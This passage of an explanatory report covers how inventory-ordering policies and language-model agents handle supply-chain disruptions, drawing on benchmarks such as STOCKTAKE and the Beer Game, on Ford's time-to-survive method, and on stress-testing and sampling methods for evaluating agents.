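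score = profit − λ × (sum of squared violations)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the researchers' tests it changed average profit by no more than 0.26%.

This kind of penalty could distinguish policy B, which ignores bottles on the road, from policy A even if the data covers only normal weeks, with no late deliveries. The penalty depends on how the order would change if one more bottle were on the road, and a program can calculate that even when there are none.

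Training applies the penalty only in the situations the policy visits. A network could respond correctly when one bottle is late and still go wrong when 600 are. Maggiar and colleagues warn that the penalty guarantees nothing elsewhere, and found that policies trained without it broke the rules in some parts of their range. They also caution that a policy may be poorly tuned when nothing is on the way, because this seldom happens in training. A long closure can produce that situation. Their test on realistic data uses sales from an Ecuadorian grocer, including a spike around the earthquake of April 2016, but keeps the lead time at five weeks throughout.

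The Residual policy in gym-invmgmt adds a learned correction to a base-stock rule. Across all 22 scenarios, it scored 73 with demand information and 58 without. The benchmark's echelon base-stock rule, which has no learned part, scored 72 and 58. If the two start from similar rules, most of Residual's performance probably comes from its base-stock rule.

Inventory theory can therefore help with values beyond the recorded range and, to some extent, with new combinations, as long as its assumptions still hold. It helps least when a disruption changes the effect of placing an order, because the rules above assume that goods on order will arrive. If the wholesaler cancels 600 bottles and the software still counts them, the base-stock form subtracts them just as policy A did, and the penalty pushes the network toward doing the same.

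Xie and colleagues point out that a network can in principle learn to undo the base-stock form, for example by raising its target by those 600 bottles. Training would reward this only if it included cancelled orders. Maggiar and colleagues decided against hard-wiring a complete optimal rule for a similar reason: small changes in how the supply chain works could quickly make it obsolete.

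## How do language-model agents handle disruptions?

A trained ordering policy can respond only to the inputs its designers gave it, whereas a language-model agent can also read a port report or a supplier's scorecard, work out what has gone wrong and change its order. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, and measures separately how well they diagnose problems and how well they order. In runs completed in July 2026, all four models noticed most of the problems, but two still did worse on average than a simple rule that ignored every warning sign.

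### Half a year of hidden problems

The agent buys stock for a European electronics importer for 26 weeks. Customers want about 20 units a week, and the importer loses the sale if its warehouse is empty.

| Item | Cost per unit |
|---|---|
| Sea freight through Suez, about three weeks | $4 |
| Sea freight around the Cape, about four weeks | $6 |
| Air freight, arriving the next week, at most 20 units a week | $15 |
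| Holding stock for a week, in the warehouse or in transit | $1 |
| A missed sale | $20 |

The agent can also switch suppliers, fix its freight rate for several weeks, or pay for an inspection or an expert report.

Demand, the supplier, freight prices, the destination port, product quality and the canal each switch between normal and bad states at random, independently of one another. The agent sees only symptoms, such as how many days ships wait for a berth, and some of these are misleading. The supplier's scorecard overstates its performance by one grade, and canal traffic falls just as far in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. The agent must write down its reasoning before each order.

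A random seed fixes all the problems before the agent begins, and the agent's orders can't change them, so every agent given the same seed faces the same problems over the half-year. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds from a pool of 200, leaving out those where good decisions made little difference. Twelve contain short, separate problems, 15 contain several weeks of port congestion that overlap with a rise in demand, and 23 contain three or more problems at once.

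Two other policies set the scale for the agent's score. One is an order-up-to rule with a target of about 93 units, which does not use the symptoms. The other is an oracle that, unusually, receives the same weekly information as the agent. It keeps a probability for every hidden state, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest action from a short menu.

skill = (cost of the rule − cost of the agent) ÷ (cost of the rule − cost of the oracle)

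On one seed, costs were $9,101 with the rule, $6,932 on average with the oracle, and $8,539 with Claude Sonnet 5, which gives Claude a skill score of 0.26. A score below 0 means the agent would have done better by following the rule.

| Model | Separate problems | Long congestion | Pileups | All seeds | Seeds on which it beat the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
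| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.62 | −0.68 | 0.24 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the rule on more than half of the seeds, but its bad runs were expensive enough to pull its average below zero. Three of the four models scored best on pileups. One likely reason is that the rule does badly there, while a single short problem leaves little to gain and plenty of room to overreact. Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, and seven of its nine losses to the rule came in pileups.

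### Noticing a problem and acting on it

The models noticed disruptions about equally well, so noticing does not explain their differences in skill. Across the 50 seeds, there were 283 spells in which one of the six factors was in a bad state. Each model named between 84% and 88% of them in its written reasoning, on average within half a week of the start. The two models with the lowest skill named them slightly sooner than the other two.

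In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a disruption but still ran out of stock. In week 16 the agent noted that the port was becoming congested and skipped its sea order until conditions improved. By week 22 the warehouse was empty. The agent counted 104 units in transit as four to five weeks of cover and ordered nothing, but those units were delayed by the congestion it had reported. It ended four consecutive weeks with no stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 per week, and the delayed goods then arrived together. The oracle kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

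The order-up-to rule made a similar mistake in the shampoo example when it counted 1,200 bottles behind a closed road as stock. The rule's inputs did not include the closure, but Claude Sonnet 5 had described the congestion in its own words.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake, overreacting to a two-week closure of the canal. It correctly identified the closure, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew goods in and ordered 80 units by sea on top of 117 already on the way, almost ten weeks of demand in total. The canal soon reopened, but the agent still had to pay the fees and storage costs, and the run ended with a skill of −1.45.

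Claude Sonnet 5 could overspend as well. On each of the nine seeds where it lost to the rule, its air freight bill alone exceeded its margin of loss. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was overpaying to deal with genuine problems.

GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. On 87% of the seeds that contained a price spike, it never fixed its freight rate, although doing so is free and can save a lot if done before the peak. On 63% of the seeds with serious quality problems, it never ordered an inspection, which Deb and Krishnan count as a failure to act. But skipping inspection may often have been the right choice at the benchmark's prices. When quality is at its worst, a batch of 25 units contains 1.5 defective ones on average. An inspection costs $40, recovers about 70% of those, and saves at most $35 on each, or about $37 in total.

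In the seeds with long congestion, between 34% and 43% of the weeks in which a model correctly named a current problem still ended with a stockout. This figure is easy to misread as a measure of how well the models responded. Severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to handle, so all four models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they named the problem than in weeks when they missed it (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5). A stockout may also result from an order placed weeks earlier. The two models with the lowest skill had few stockouts in weeks when they named the problem, apparently because they overpaid for protection.

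Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in choosing actions (control) rather than in estimating the situation, but the evidence doesn't fully separate the two. Responding well to congestion requires knowing that the port is blocked and roughly how long it will stay blocked. The oracle is given the figures for this: congestion has an 85% chance of continuing from one week to the next, for at most eight weeks. The agents' instructions don't include them, so some of the gap between agent and oracle could come from poor guesses about duration. The missing figures don't excuse the agents for doing worse than the order-up-to rule, though, because that rule has no information about duration either.

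About 52% of the benchmark's weeks also contain at least one disruption, and the instructions describe every type in advance. The scores therefore measure how agents handle frequent disruptions they have been told about, but a firm's next disruption may be rarer and less familiar.

### Different orders from the same situation

Each model played each seed only once, so STOCKTAKE can't show whether a model would place the same orders if it played a seed again. Orders can differ between identical runs because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Long and colleagues measured this by having language models play the Beer Game 30 times with the same demand and instructions.

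Their 25-week game contains no supply disruption, only the usual single step in demand from 4 cases a week to 8.

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Spread (standard deviation ÷ average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
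| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

A firm that ran GPT-5 mini only once might have seen a cost near the average and not learned that an identical run could cost more than twice as much.

Human results also vary widely. Long and colleagues list costs for six student teams that played 25 weeks, after excluding a seventh as an anomaly. Two of the six had costs above 11,000. The paper gives the teams' average as 6,739, although the six listed totals average 6,239. The median was about 3,530, which is lower than GPT-5 mini's average, so the claim that GPT-5 mini beats human teams depends heavily on the two worst teams. The claim is stronger for Qwen-3 4B, whose average matches the best team's result.

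The differences between runs grow as the game goes on. Suppose the retailer's agent orders 9 cases in one run and 12 in another. The wholesaler then faces different demand in each run, so it orders different amounts too, and both players start the next week with different stock. Long and colleagues call this growth "agent bullwhip". In their runs with Qwen-3 4B, orders differed little between runs at the retailer but a lot at the distributor and factory, and the differences were larger in later weeks. The pattern remained even when customer demand was constant at 4 cases a week.

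To show how small errors add up, the researchers analyse a simplified chain in which every player follows an order-up-to rule but sets its target with a random error. Let σ be the standard deviation of that error. With four players, the variance of the factory's orders (the square of their standard deviation) is

variance ≥ 2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand the target covers, and λ is the weight the forecast gives to the latest order. If the target covers three weeks and λ is 0.2, Γ is 2.6. With these values, an error of one case at each player produces a standard deviation of at least 7.5 cases in the factory's orders. Language models don't have to follow such a rule, so the formula illustrates the mechanism but does not predict their orders.

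### Votes, training and a spending cap

A common remedy for random answers is to ask the model several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 samples and then with 100. Runs still differed widely, and the extreme orders persisted. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy that voting could uncover. It overreacts to backlogs or neglects goods already on the way, and a majority of its answers can contain the same mistake. A shared mistake alone wouldn't make the runs differ, but a close vote can. If the model suggests ordering 8 cases about as often as 20, the winning answer may change from one run to the next, and the supply chain then magnifies the difference.

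Further training worked much better. The researchers simulated groups of games and compared the costs that followed each order with those from the same week in the other games. Training then made the model more likely to place the orders that led to lower costs. All four players shared one model, so it learned from every position in the chain. The average cost fell by 40%, and the cost of the worst run fell by 52%.

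In the training games, demand varied around an average that stayed fixed for the whole game. In the test, demand suddenly doubled, which had not happened in training, and the improvement still carried over. This is evidence that a trained language model can extrapolate to a modest change in demand. It is much weaker evidence that the model can handle late or missing deliveries, because the chain's structure and delays were the same in training and in the test.

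The method also needs information that firms may not have. When the researchers trained a separate model for each player on that player's own costs, the chain did worse than with no further training. In a real supply chain, the retailer and its suppliers are often separate companies that don't share their costs with each other.

A spending cap requires no training. When Long and colleagues limited the agents' total spending to twice total customer demand, Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell by 22% and the cost of its worst run fell by 45%. They also report a saving of only 3% for what they call the same model. That figure matches a 20-week game in which costs fell from 728 to 708, but the results table for that game labels the model Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. The 22% saving comes from the 25-week results above, so the two figures are from games of different lengths and possibly different models.

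The cap stops the largest panic orders but does not change the agent's judgement. It also requires knowing total demand in advance. A cap based on normal sales could block orders a firm needs during a lasting surge in demand, so choosing the limit is a separate problem.

### Habits that make a shortage worse

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, looked for known human ordering biases in five older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B. In one task, the agent orders stock for a single sales period and can't reorder. People tend to order too close to average demand, even when a missed sale costs far more than a spare unit. The researchers measure this with an anchoring factor α:

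order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

The factor α measures how far an agent's order shifts from the best order toward average demand. If average demand is 100 and the best order is 140, an agent with α = 0 orders 140 and an agent with α = 1 orders 100. GPT-4o scored about 1 and GPT-4.1 about 0.4, which would mean an order of 124. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, so it would order 85, which is below average demand even though the best order is above it. Only Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no such bias. Asking Qwen-2.5-72B to reflect before answering cut its factor from about 0.7 to 0.25.

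Like the lean policy described earlier, a bias towards the average leaves too little stock for an unusual week. Doing well in this task also did not guarantee doing well in a longer one. In the Beer Game, all five models amplified swings in demand, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite most of all. Letting agents see information about their partners more than halved this amplification for Qwen-2.5-72B.

Language-model agents may handle uncertain delivery times especially poorly. GPT-4o had the second-lowest cost in the Beer Game, where goods arrive on a fixed schedule. In a task with random delivery times, it had the highest cost, at 1,090 per period compared with 332 for GPT-4.1. Zhao and colleagues infer that models cope less well with uncertain timing than with uncertain quantities. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but the inference is worth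 testing properly because so many disruptions reach the buyer as late deliveries.

### A claimed success under export bans

A simulator could check a language model's plans before the agent acts, in case they sound right but overlook physical limits. Luo builds ReflectiChain to do this for the simulated semiconductor chain of six companies. The language model proposes several actions. A second language model scores each one for compliance with the rules, a learned simulator predicts each action's physical results, and the system chooses the action with the best combined score. It later reviews recent decisions and adjusts the first model's settings.

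Luo describes one step under an export ban in which the scoring model gave all three proposals 85 out of 100. The simulator predicted that one would cause a harmful build-up of stock, and the system chose another. A similar check might have helped Claude Sonnet 5, because a week-by-week projection of arrivals would have shown the warehouse running empty.

Under bans and shortages, the reported average reward per step was 250% higher with the system than for the best language model without it. A measure of how far the chain stayed in operation rose from 13.3% to 88.5%, but that comparison uses the weaker of two language models, and the other reached 26.7%. Both models, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM2.5-7B, were small and complied with every rule largely by halting operations. A language model generated the bans and other shocks.

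A later version, described in Luo's *ReflectiChain* (2026), uses ten sites and adds DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. Its main result is a 33% rise in a score for how consistent the agent's stated reasoning is. A higher score may not mean better decisions, since agents in STOCKTAKE often explained a problem correctly and still ordered badly. With DeepSeek-V3.2, ReflectiChain followed the constraints 84.3% of the time, against 82.1% for the best alternative. On another measure, labelled TS, it scored 1.85, while the other language-model methods scored between 2.11 and 9.15. Luo attributes this to a design that puts compliance ahead of profit.

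Luo also acknowledges that the evaluation is partly circular. The language model that scores the agent's plans belongs to the same family as the component that generates hostile disruptions. Fixed rules check hard limits, such as whether a shipment exceeds the available stock, but a language model still makes the softer judgements. An agent might score well because it shares the scoring model's assumptions. The supply chain is also synthetic, so the results justify testing the idea independently but are weak evidence that it works in a real export ban.

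### Does broad knowledge help with new events?

The main argument for using language models in a disruption is that their training covers far more than any firm's sales record. Luo's earlier paper contrasts language models, which can take on tasks without specific training, with reinforcement learning, which is fragile in unfamiliar conditions. Long and colleagues also ask whether general models can manage a supply chain without modification.

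STOCKTAKE supports part of this argument. Its agents had no training in the simulated import business, yet they recognised most problems almost at once from noisy and sometimes misleading data. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 also acted on this understanding well enough to beat the order-up-to rule on at least 80% of the seeds. General progress in language models seems to help too. In the Beer Game, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70% without further training.

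A model can know about supply chains without being able to carry out a long task in one. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) tested both abilities. Without reference material, GPT-4.1 answered 69% of questions about supply chain work correctly and GPT-5 answered 66%. When the models had to look up order records with a series of software tools, GPT-4.1 retrieved 12% of the required information and GPT-5 retrieved 36%. With a written procedure to follow, GPT-5 retrieved 85%, but GPT-4.1 retrieved only 16%.

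These were routine queries, such as why an order had been cancelled, so the figures can't be applied directly to disruptions. They do suggest that a capable model benefits greatly from instructions prepared beforehand, but a firm may have none for a truly new event.

The gains from further training in the Beer Game support the same conclusion. Qwen-3 4B had probably learned many general facts about supply chains from its training text, but practice in the game still cut its costs by 40%. Broad knowledge seems to help an agent recognise what is wrong more than decide how much to order and for how long. A firm could therefore use the language model to turn news and port reports into estimates, such as a lead time of 12 weeks, and a planning program to calculate the order. ReflectiChain comes closest to this arrangement, but its evaluation is too weak to show how well the arrangement would work.

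None of these experiments tests the strongest form of the argument, in which an agent meets a kind of event that nobody has described to it. STOCKTAKE's instructions describe how a canal closure unfolds, including the false alarms, and the agent in ReflectiChain reads the text of the restrictions it has to follow. Giving the agent this information is realistic for some disruptions, since governments publish export rules and the press reports canal closures. But a supplier that quietly starts rationing may not explain why.

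The results are also specific to the models tested. The newest are the four in STOCKTAKE, which covers no model released after July 2026. The models in AIM-Bench date from 2025 or earlier. Later models may well do better, but a lower average cost alone would not show that they are reliable. In the Beer Game, Llama 4 Maverick's costs were 82% lower than those of the older Llama 3.3 70B, but the worst of its 30 runs still cost more than twice its average.

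## How can an agent be tested on a disruption that has never happened?

A firm can estimate the effects of an unprecedented closure even though it can't measure how often one will happen. In a simulation, it shuts a supplier or a route, lets the agent keep ordering and counts the lost sales. Ford and researchers at MIT used this kind of test to find weak points in Ford's supply chain years before AI agents placed orders. With a small change, the test can also measure how much of a loss comes from the agent's decisions.

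### Time to recover and time to survive

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a three-year project at Ford, whose direct suppliers made parts at about 4,400 sites. Ford's managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of all those sites would take two or three years and be obsolete by the end. The researchers therefore put off estimating how likely each disruption was. They argue that the damage often depends on how long a disruption lasts, whatever its cause, and that the practical responses are often the same across causes too. For example, a fire or a flood that stops the same factory for six weeks leaves Ford short of the same parts.

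The method compares two durations. Time to recover is how long a site takes to return to full operation after a disruption. Time to survive is the longest the whole supply chain can run without that site before it starts to lose output or sales. If a site needs eight weeks to recover and the chain can survive for five, the chain is exposed to losses for three weeks.

Suppose the shampoo shops have 300 bottles, sell 100 a week and lose any customer who finds an empty shelf. Their wholesaler closes for eight weeks. A backup supplier can deliver up to 40 bottles a week, starting at once, so stock falls by 60 a week:

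time to survive = stock ÷ (weekly sales − weekly backup supply) = 300 ÷ (100 − 40) = 5 weeks

Over the eight weeks, customers want 800 bottles and the shops can offer 300 + 8 × 40 = 620, so the shops lose 180 sales.

Ford's model does this for a network with many products and several tiers of suppliers. It removes one site for that site's recovery time, and an optimisation program then finds the combination of reallocating stock, switching suppliers and idling plants that minimises the loss. In one run covering 4,534 sites, 2,773 could fail without any loss of vehicle production, while 408 had a very high impact. Ford had overlooked some of the serious ones, including the source of a cheap sensor, because it spent little money there. A two-week stoppage at one of the newly identified sites could cost up to $2.5 billion in revenue. These figures illustrate the method better than they measure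 Ford's risk, because the researchers masked the company's data. Elsewhere they count 2,600 sites with some impact, whereas this run implies 1,761.

In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague used the same two durations to estimate when typical companies would run out of stock because of COVID-19, and to predict that factory shutdowns in the US and Europe would peak in mid-March. Press reports from the week of 16 March described widespread shutdowns, according to *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) from Purdue University, which now employs Simchi-Levi. Some plants closed that week to protect their workers, not because they lacked parts. The forecast is still a rare example of such an estimate published before the event.

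### The agent's share of the loss

Ford's model assumes the best possible response, which an agent may not find. To measure the difference, a firm can simulate the same closure twice, once with the agent's decisions and once with the best available ones.

| Decisions during the eight-week closure | Time to survive | Weeks uncovered | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the backup supplier from the first week | 5 weeks | 3 | 180 |
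| Use it once the shelves are empty | 3 weeks | 5 | 300 |
| Never use it | 3 weeks | 5 | 500 |

An agent that waits until shelves are empty before responding leaves five weeks uncovered. Better decisions could cover two of those weeks, but covering the other three would require more stock or another supplier. An agent that never uses the backup has the same survival time but loses 200 more sales, so the firm should measure lost sales as well as survival time.

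Every run in the table starts with 300 bottles, so the runs test only how the agent responds to a closure. But the agent also decides how much stock the shops hold beforehand. If it normally keeps 240 bottles, the stock will last only four weeks even with the best response. The firm should repeat the test starting from the agent's usual stock level, and start the closure on many dates, because the shops hold more just after a delivery than just before one.

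The simulation also has to continue after the supplier reopens. In the earlier example, policies A and B last equally long while the road is closed because no orders arrive, so they would score the same in a test that ended with the closure. The excess stock ordered under policy B arrives only after the road reopens.

A disruption can leave a firm with too much stock from the start. *Identifying Risk Exposure in a Global Retail Supply Chain*, an MIT thesis, defines survival time as the time until storage is full when demand is disrupted. If shops hold 300 bottles, have room for 600 in total, and an agent keeps ordering 100 a week after sales drop to 50 a week, the shops run out of room in six weeks.

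Ford's "best response" also needs adjusting before it can serve as a standard for an agent. It ignores lead times, on the grounds that they are short compared with a major disruption. If the shampoo shops' backup supplier needs two weeks to make its first delivery, they survive for about 3.7 weeks instead of five, however good their decisions are. The basic model also assumes the length of the disruption is known from the first day. Simchi-Levi and colleagues show that the best plan for one length can be worse than another plan if the disruption ends sooner. Their algorithm finds a plan that no alternative can beat at every length the manager considers possible.

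Recovery times are uncertain even before a disruption, because suppliers tend to underestimate them. A firm can use survival times to decide where this matters. If a chain can last 20 weeks without a site, it makes little difference whether the supplier needs four weeks or eight to recover. If it can last only five, an eight-week recovery would be too long, so the firm needs to discuss the estimate in detail with the supplier.

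### Where the scenarios come from

The simplest test scenarios come from past disruptions. A firm can run an agent through the delivery times of the Red Sea diversions or the sales of March 2020. The delays, prices and demand in such data are consistent with each other because they occurred together. But the record only contains what buyers received for the orders they placed. If they ordered 200 bottles and got 80, the record doesn't show how many they would have received if they had ordered 400. The event must also be absent from the agent's training data, which is hard to arrange for a language model. A model that recognises March 2020 may stock up on toilet paper because its training text includes what happened next. Removing names and dates helps, but the model could still recognise the event from a distinctive pattern.

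A firm can test an agent on conditions outside the historical record by stretching the simulation's parameters. It might raise the lead time from two weeks to four, eight and twelve to find where the agent's losses begin to grow much faster than those of a good reference policy. However, the simulated business still works the way it always did, so goods arrive late but never fail to arrive. The speed of the change also matters, because an agent that copes when the lead time rises to twelve weeks over a year may fail when it jumps to six overnight.

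Combinations of shocks quickly become too numerous to test. Ford's 4,534 sites make about 10 million pairs and 15 billion triples, most of which are unlikely to fail together. It is better to test groups that a single event could disrupt, such as all the suppliers in one region or all the goods that pass through one port. Ford's model can also remove every source of one part at once. Identifying these groups accurately requires a good map of the supply chain. Carmakers usually know a lot about their direct suppliers and much less about the suppliers behind them, so two sources that seem independent may both rely on the same chemical plant.

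Experts can describe changes that stretching a simulator's parameters would not produce. For example, a government might ban exports, or a supplier might serve its largest customers first. Someone then has to turn each description into weekly quantities, which involves a lot of guesswork. Experts also tend to think of events like those they have seen. If the team that built the training simulator also writes the test scenarios, the test will probably miss whatever the team overlooked in training. Planners, freight agents and suppliers' staff who did not help build the agent are a useful check.

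### Automated search for failures

A computer can also look for an agent's weak points directly. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a search program plays against the system under test. For an ordering agent, it would choose each week's disturbances, such as which deliveries fail and how many bottles customers want. The agent places its order, the simulator works out the result, and the search program tries again with other disturbances. It is looking for the most likely series of disturbances that ends in a failure, which the firm has to define beforehand. A simplified version of its score for one simulated history is

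score = sum over weeks of log p(that week's disturbances) − penalty if no failure occurs

Here p is the probability that an assumed model assigns to the disturbances. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely history that ends in failure scores highest among the failures. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), the penalty can include an extra term that ranks histories without a failure. A test of an agent that orders stock could rank these histories by how low the stock fell, which would help guide the search before it found its first failure.

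The score includes probability because almost any system fails under extreme enough conditions. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. Similarly, every ordering agent runs out of stock if nothing arrives for a year, so a firm learns nothing from a search that finds this failure.

Suppose the shampoo shops start each week with 200 bottles and normally receive another 100 in time to sell them. Each delivery has a 5% chance of failing, and each week there is a 1% chance that customers hoard and want 300 bottles. The table shows two ways 100 customers could be left without a bottle, and the chance that each begins in a given week.

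| Series of disturbances | If deliveries fail independently | If a failed delivery makes the next one 80% likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Three failed deliveries in a row | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 31 |
| One failed delivery in a week of hoarding | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The search can return different results for the same agent, depending on the model of disturbances. If the model treats delivery failures as independent, the search would return the hoarding week. If failed deliveries tend to follow one another in the model, as they do when a road is closed, it would return the three missed deliveries.

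The method does not require access to the agent's internal workings. In one version, the tester only has to control the simulator's random numbers and see whether a failure occurred, so a firm could use it on an agent bought from a vendor. Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system and reported the near-collisions they found to the system's developers. Later work extended it to self-driving cars. Ordering agents can be tested the same way, but there is little evidence yet on how well the method finds their failures.

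A differential version runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where the one under test fails and a baseline doesn't. A firm that retrains its agent every few weeks could use this to compare each new version with the last. If the baseline were the order-up-to rule, the search would skip closures so severe that the rule fails too, and focus on mistakes that this simple rule avoids.

A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Formal verification can prove that a model contains no failures, but Lee and colleagues explain that it is hard to apply to large and complicated systems. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) points out that searches also tend to keep finding a single type of failure. A firm that has found the hoarding week should therefore exclude it and search again. Starting the search from situations that experts consider critical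 can also help it cover more types of failure.

### From a failure to its probability

Finding a failure is a different task from estimating how often failures happen. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, treat the two separately. The obvious way to estimate the frequency is to simulate many histories and count the share in which the agent fails. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a NASA presentation, write this as

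estimate = (1/n) × sum of f(xᵢ), with each history xᵢ drawn from p

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if the agent fails in history i and 0 if it doesn't. When failures are rare, most of the n simulations contribute nothing, and the estimate is inaccurate. Importance sampling draws the histories from another distribution, q, in which disruptions are more common, and then corrects for having done so:

estimate = (1/n) × sum of f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each history xᵢ drawn from q

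Suppose a closure occurs in 1% of years under model p and 50% of years under q, and the models are otherwise the same. In 1,000 years simulated from q, about 500 contain a closure, and the agent fails in 200 of those and in no other year. Each closure year has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated probability of failure in a year under p is 200 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.004, or one failure in 250 years. The standard error is about 6% of the estimate. Simulating directly from p would require about 62,000 simulated years for the same precision.

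That precision accounts only for the randomness of the simulation. If closures happen once in 20 years, the correct weight is 0.1 and the agent fails once in 50 years. The 1,000 simulated years would not reveal the error in the assumed closure rate, because that rate comes from p. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* explains that a disturbance model comes from expert knowledge or real data. There is no data on a kind of disruption that has never happened, so its probability has to come from someone's judgement, however many simulations are run. An event that p leaves out adds nothing to the estimated failure rate. The estimate will also usually be too low if q almost never produces some kind of failure that p allows.

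A firm can instead report that the agent failed in 40% of the simulated closures. This figure doesn't depend on how often closures happen, so managers can combine it with whatever rate they find plausible, just as Ford considered probabilities only after calculating the damage. But it depends on the mix of closures in the test. A 40% failure rate is alarming if most of them last two weeks, but may be quite good if most last six months.

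### A sound test protocol

Barati and Hu warn that choices about the test, such as which information each method receives and how shortages are counted, can change which method performs best. A firm should settle these choices before it sees any results.

Designers should test the agent on whole classes of disruption that it never saw in training. Randomly setting aside some of the simulated histories isn't enough. If the agent trained on closures of four and eight weeks, for example, a six-week closure only tests whether it can handle a case between two it already knows. To test it on something new, designers can train it only on delays and surges in demand, then test it on a road closure. Repeating this with a different class left out each time shows which kinds of experience help with unfamiliar disruptions, but the agent must be retrained for each class, which takes time.

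Once developers have adjusted an agent to do better on a test, the test has in effect become training material, so they should withhold at least one class of disruption until the final assessment. A language model's training text probably describes every familiar class, so none can be fully withheld from it. Developers can come closest by keeping a class out of any further training and out of the prompt, and by using invented events with unfamiliar rules.

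Every policy should then face the same events, as Deb and Krishnan arranged in STOCKTAKE by fixing each seed's shocks in advance. Matching matters because costs vary far more between disruptions than between policies. If two policies' costs each have a standard deviation of σ across seeds, and a correlation of ρ when they share seeds, then

variance of the difference = 2σ² × (1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.9, matched seeds reduce the variance to a tenth, so 50 matched runs are worth about 500 unmatched ones.

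If a test fixes everything in advance, it can't show the agent's orders making a shortage worse. A test of rationing should instead fix the supplier's capacity and the other buyers' behaviour, and calculate each delivery from the orders placed. The policies then face the same rules but may receive different amounts of goods.

A fair reference policy receives the same information as the agent. A closure might cost 10,000 with the agent, 4,000 with an oracle that sees the future, and 7,000 with the best policy that lacks foresight. Half of the 6,000 gap between the agent and the oracle would then come from not knowing how long the closure will last, which no agent could avoid. Deb and Krishnan note that RetailBench, another simulated test for language models, uses a reference with data that its agents never see. Their own oracle avoids most of this problem. Because it is partly random, they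 average its cost over 20 runs per seed.

Testers should report results separately for each class of disruption, because an overall average mostly reflects how many closures, surges and combinations the designer chose to include. STOCKTAKE, for instance, contains more pileups by design than random selection would have produced. The test should also include quiet years and false alarms, because without them an agent that buys emergency stock at every rumour would look excellent.

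Averages also hide the runs that could ruin a firm. For each class, the firm should report the average of the worst 5% of runs and how long stock and orders take to return to their normal range after a disruption ends. The single worst run is a less reliable measure because it tends to get worse as the number of runs grows.

Agents that give different orders in identical situations need repeated runs on every seed. If such an agent fails badly in 5% of its attempts at a particular closure, one run has a 5% chance of showing the problem, ten runs have a 40% chance, and 59 runs have a 95% chance. This becomes expensive for a language-model agent. Running all 50 of STOCKTAKE's seeds 59 times would take 76,700 weekly decisions, and the firm might have to repeat the runs whenever the vendor changed the model. A cheaper plan is to run each seed a few times and do many more runs only for the disruptions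 that would cost the most.

### Errors of the simulator

An agent can pass all of these tests because the simulator makes disruptions easier to handle than they really are. In the shampoo shop example, the backup supplier was assumed to deliver 40 bottles a week. Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that a supplier that fails one firm has probably failed others too, and that these firms all turn to the same alternatives. If the backup can spare only 20 bottles a week, then even with the best decisions the shops survive for 3.75 weeks instead of five and lose 340 sales instead of 180. A simulator without other buyers never produces this shortage. It may also make a large panic order look like a good idea, since the supplier always has enough.

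A simulator that shows an agent only goods that have shipped, as gym-invmgmt does, can't test how the agent copes with the phantom inventory described earlier. The test should therefore give the agent the data that the firm's real software would produce, including late updates, duplicate records and cancelled orders that still appear as open.

Two simulators can also behave the same in every normal week, as policies A and B did, but differently during a closure. If one keeps unfilled orders and the other cancels them, they rank policies A and B in opposite orders, and comparing the simulators with normal operation can't show which one is right.

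A firm can run the agent in both simulators and compare the results. If they differ, the firm needs to find out which simulator's rule is correct, and in this case the wholesaler's contract or a phone call may provide the answer. Some uncertainties will remain, such as how other buyers would behave in a shortage. For those, the firm should prefer an agent that does tolerably well under all the plausible rules. It is also worthwhile to compare each simulator with a past disruption, even one from a different supplier, as long as nobody adjusted the simulator to fit that event.

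### Official stress tests

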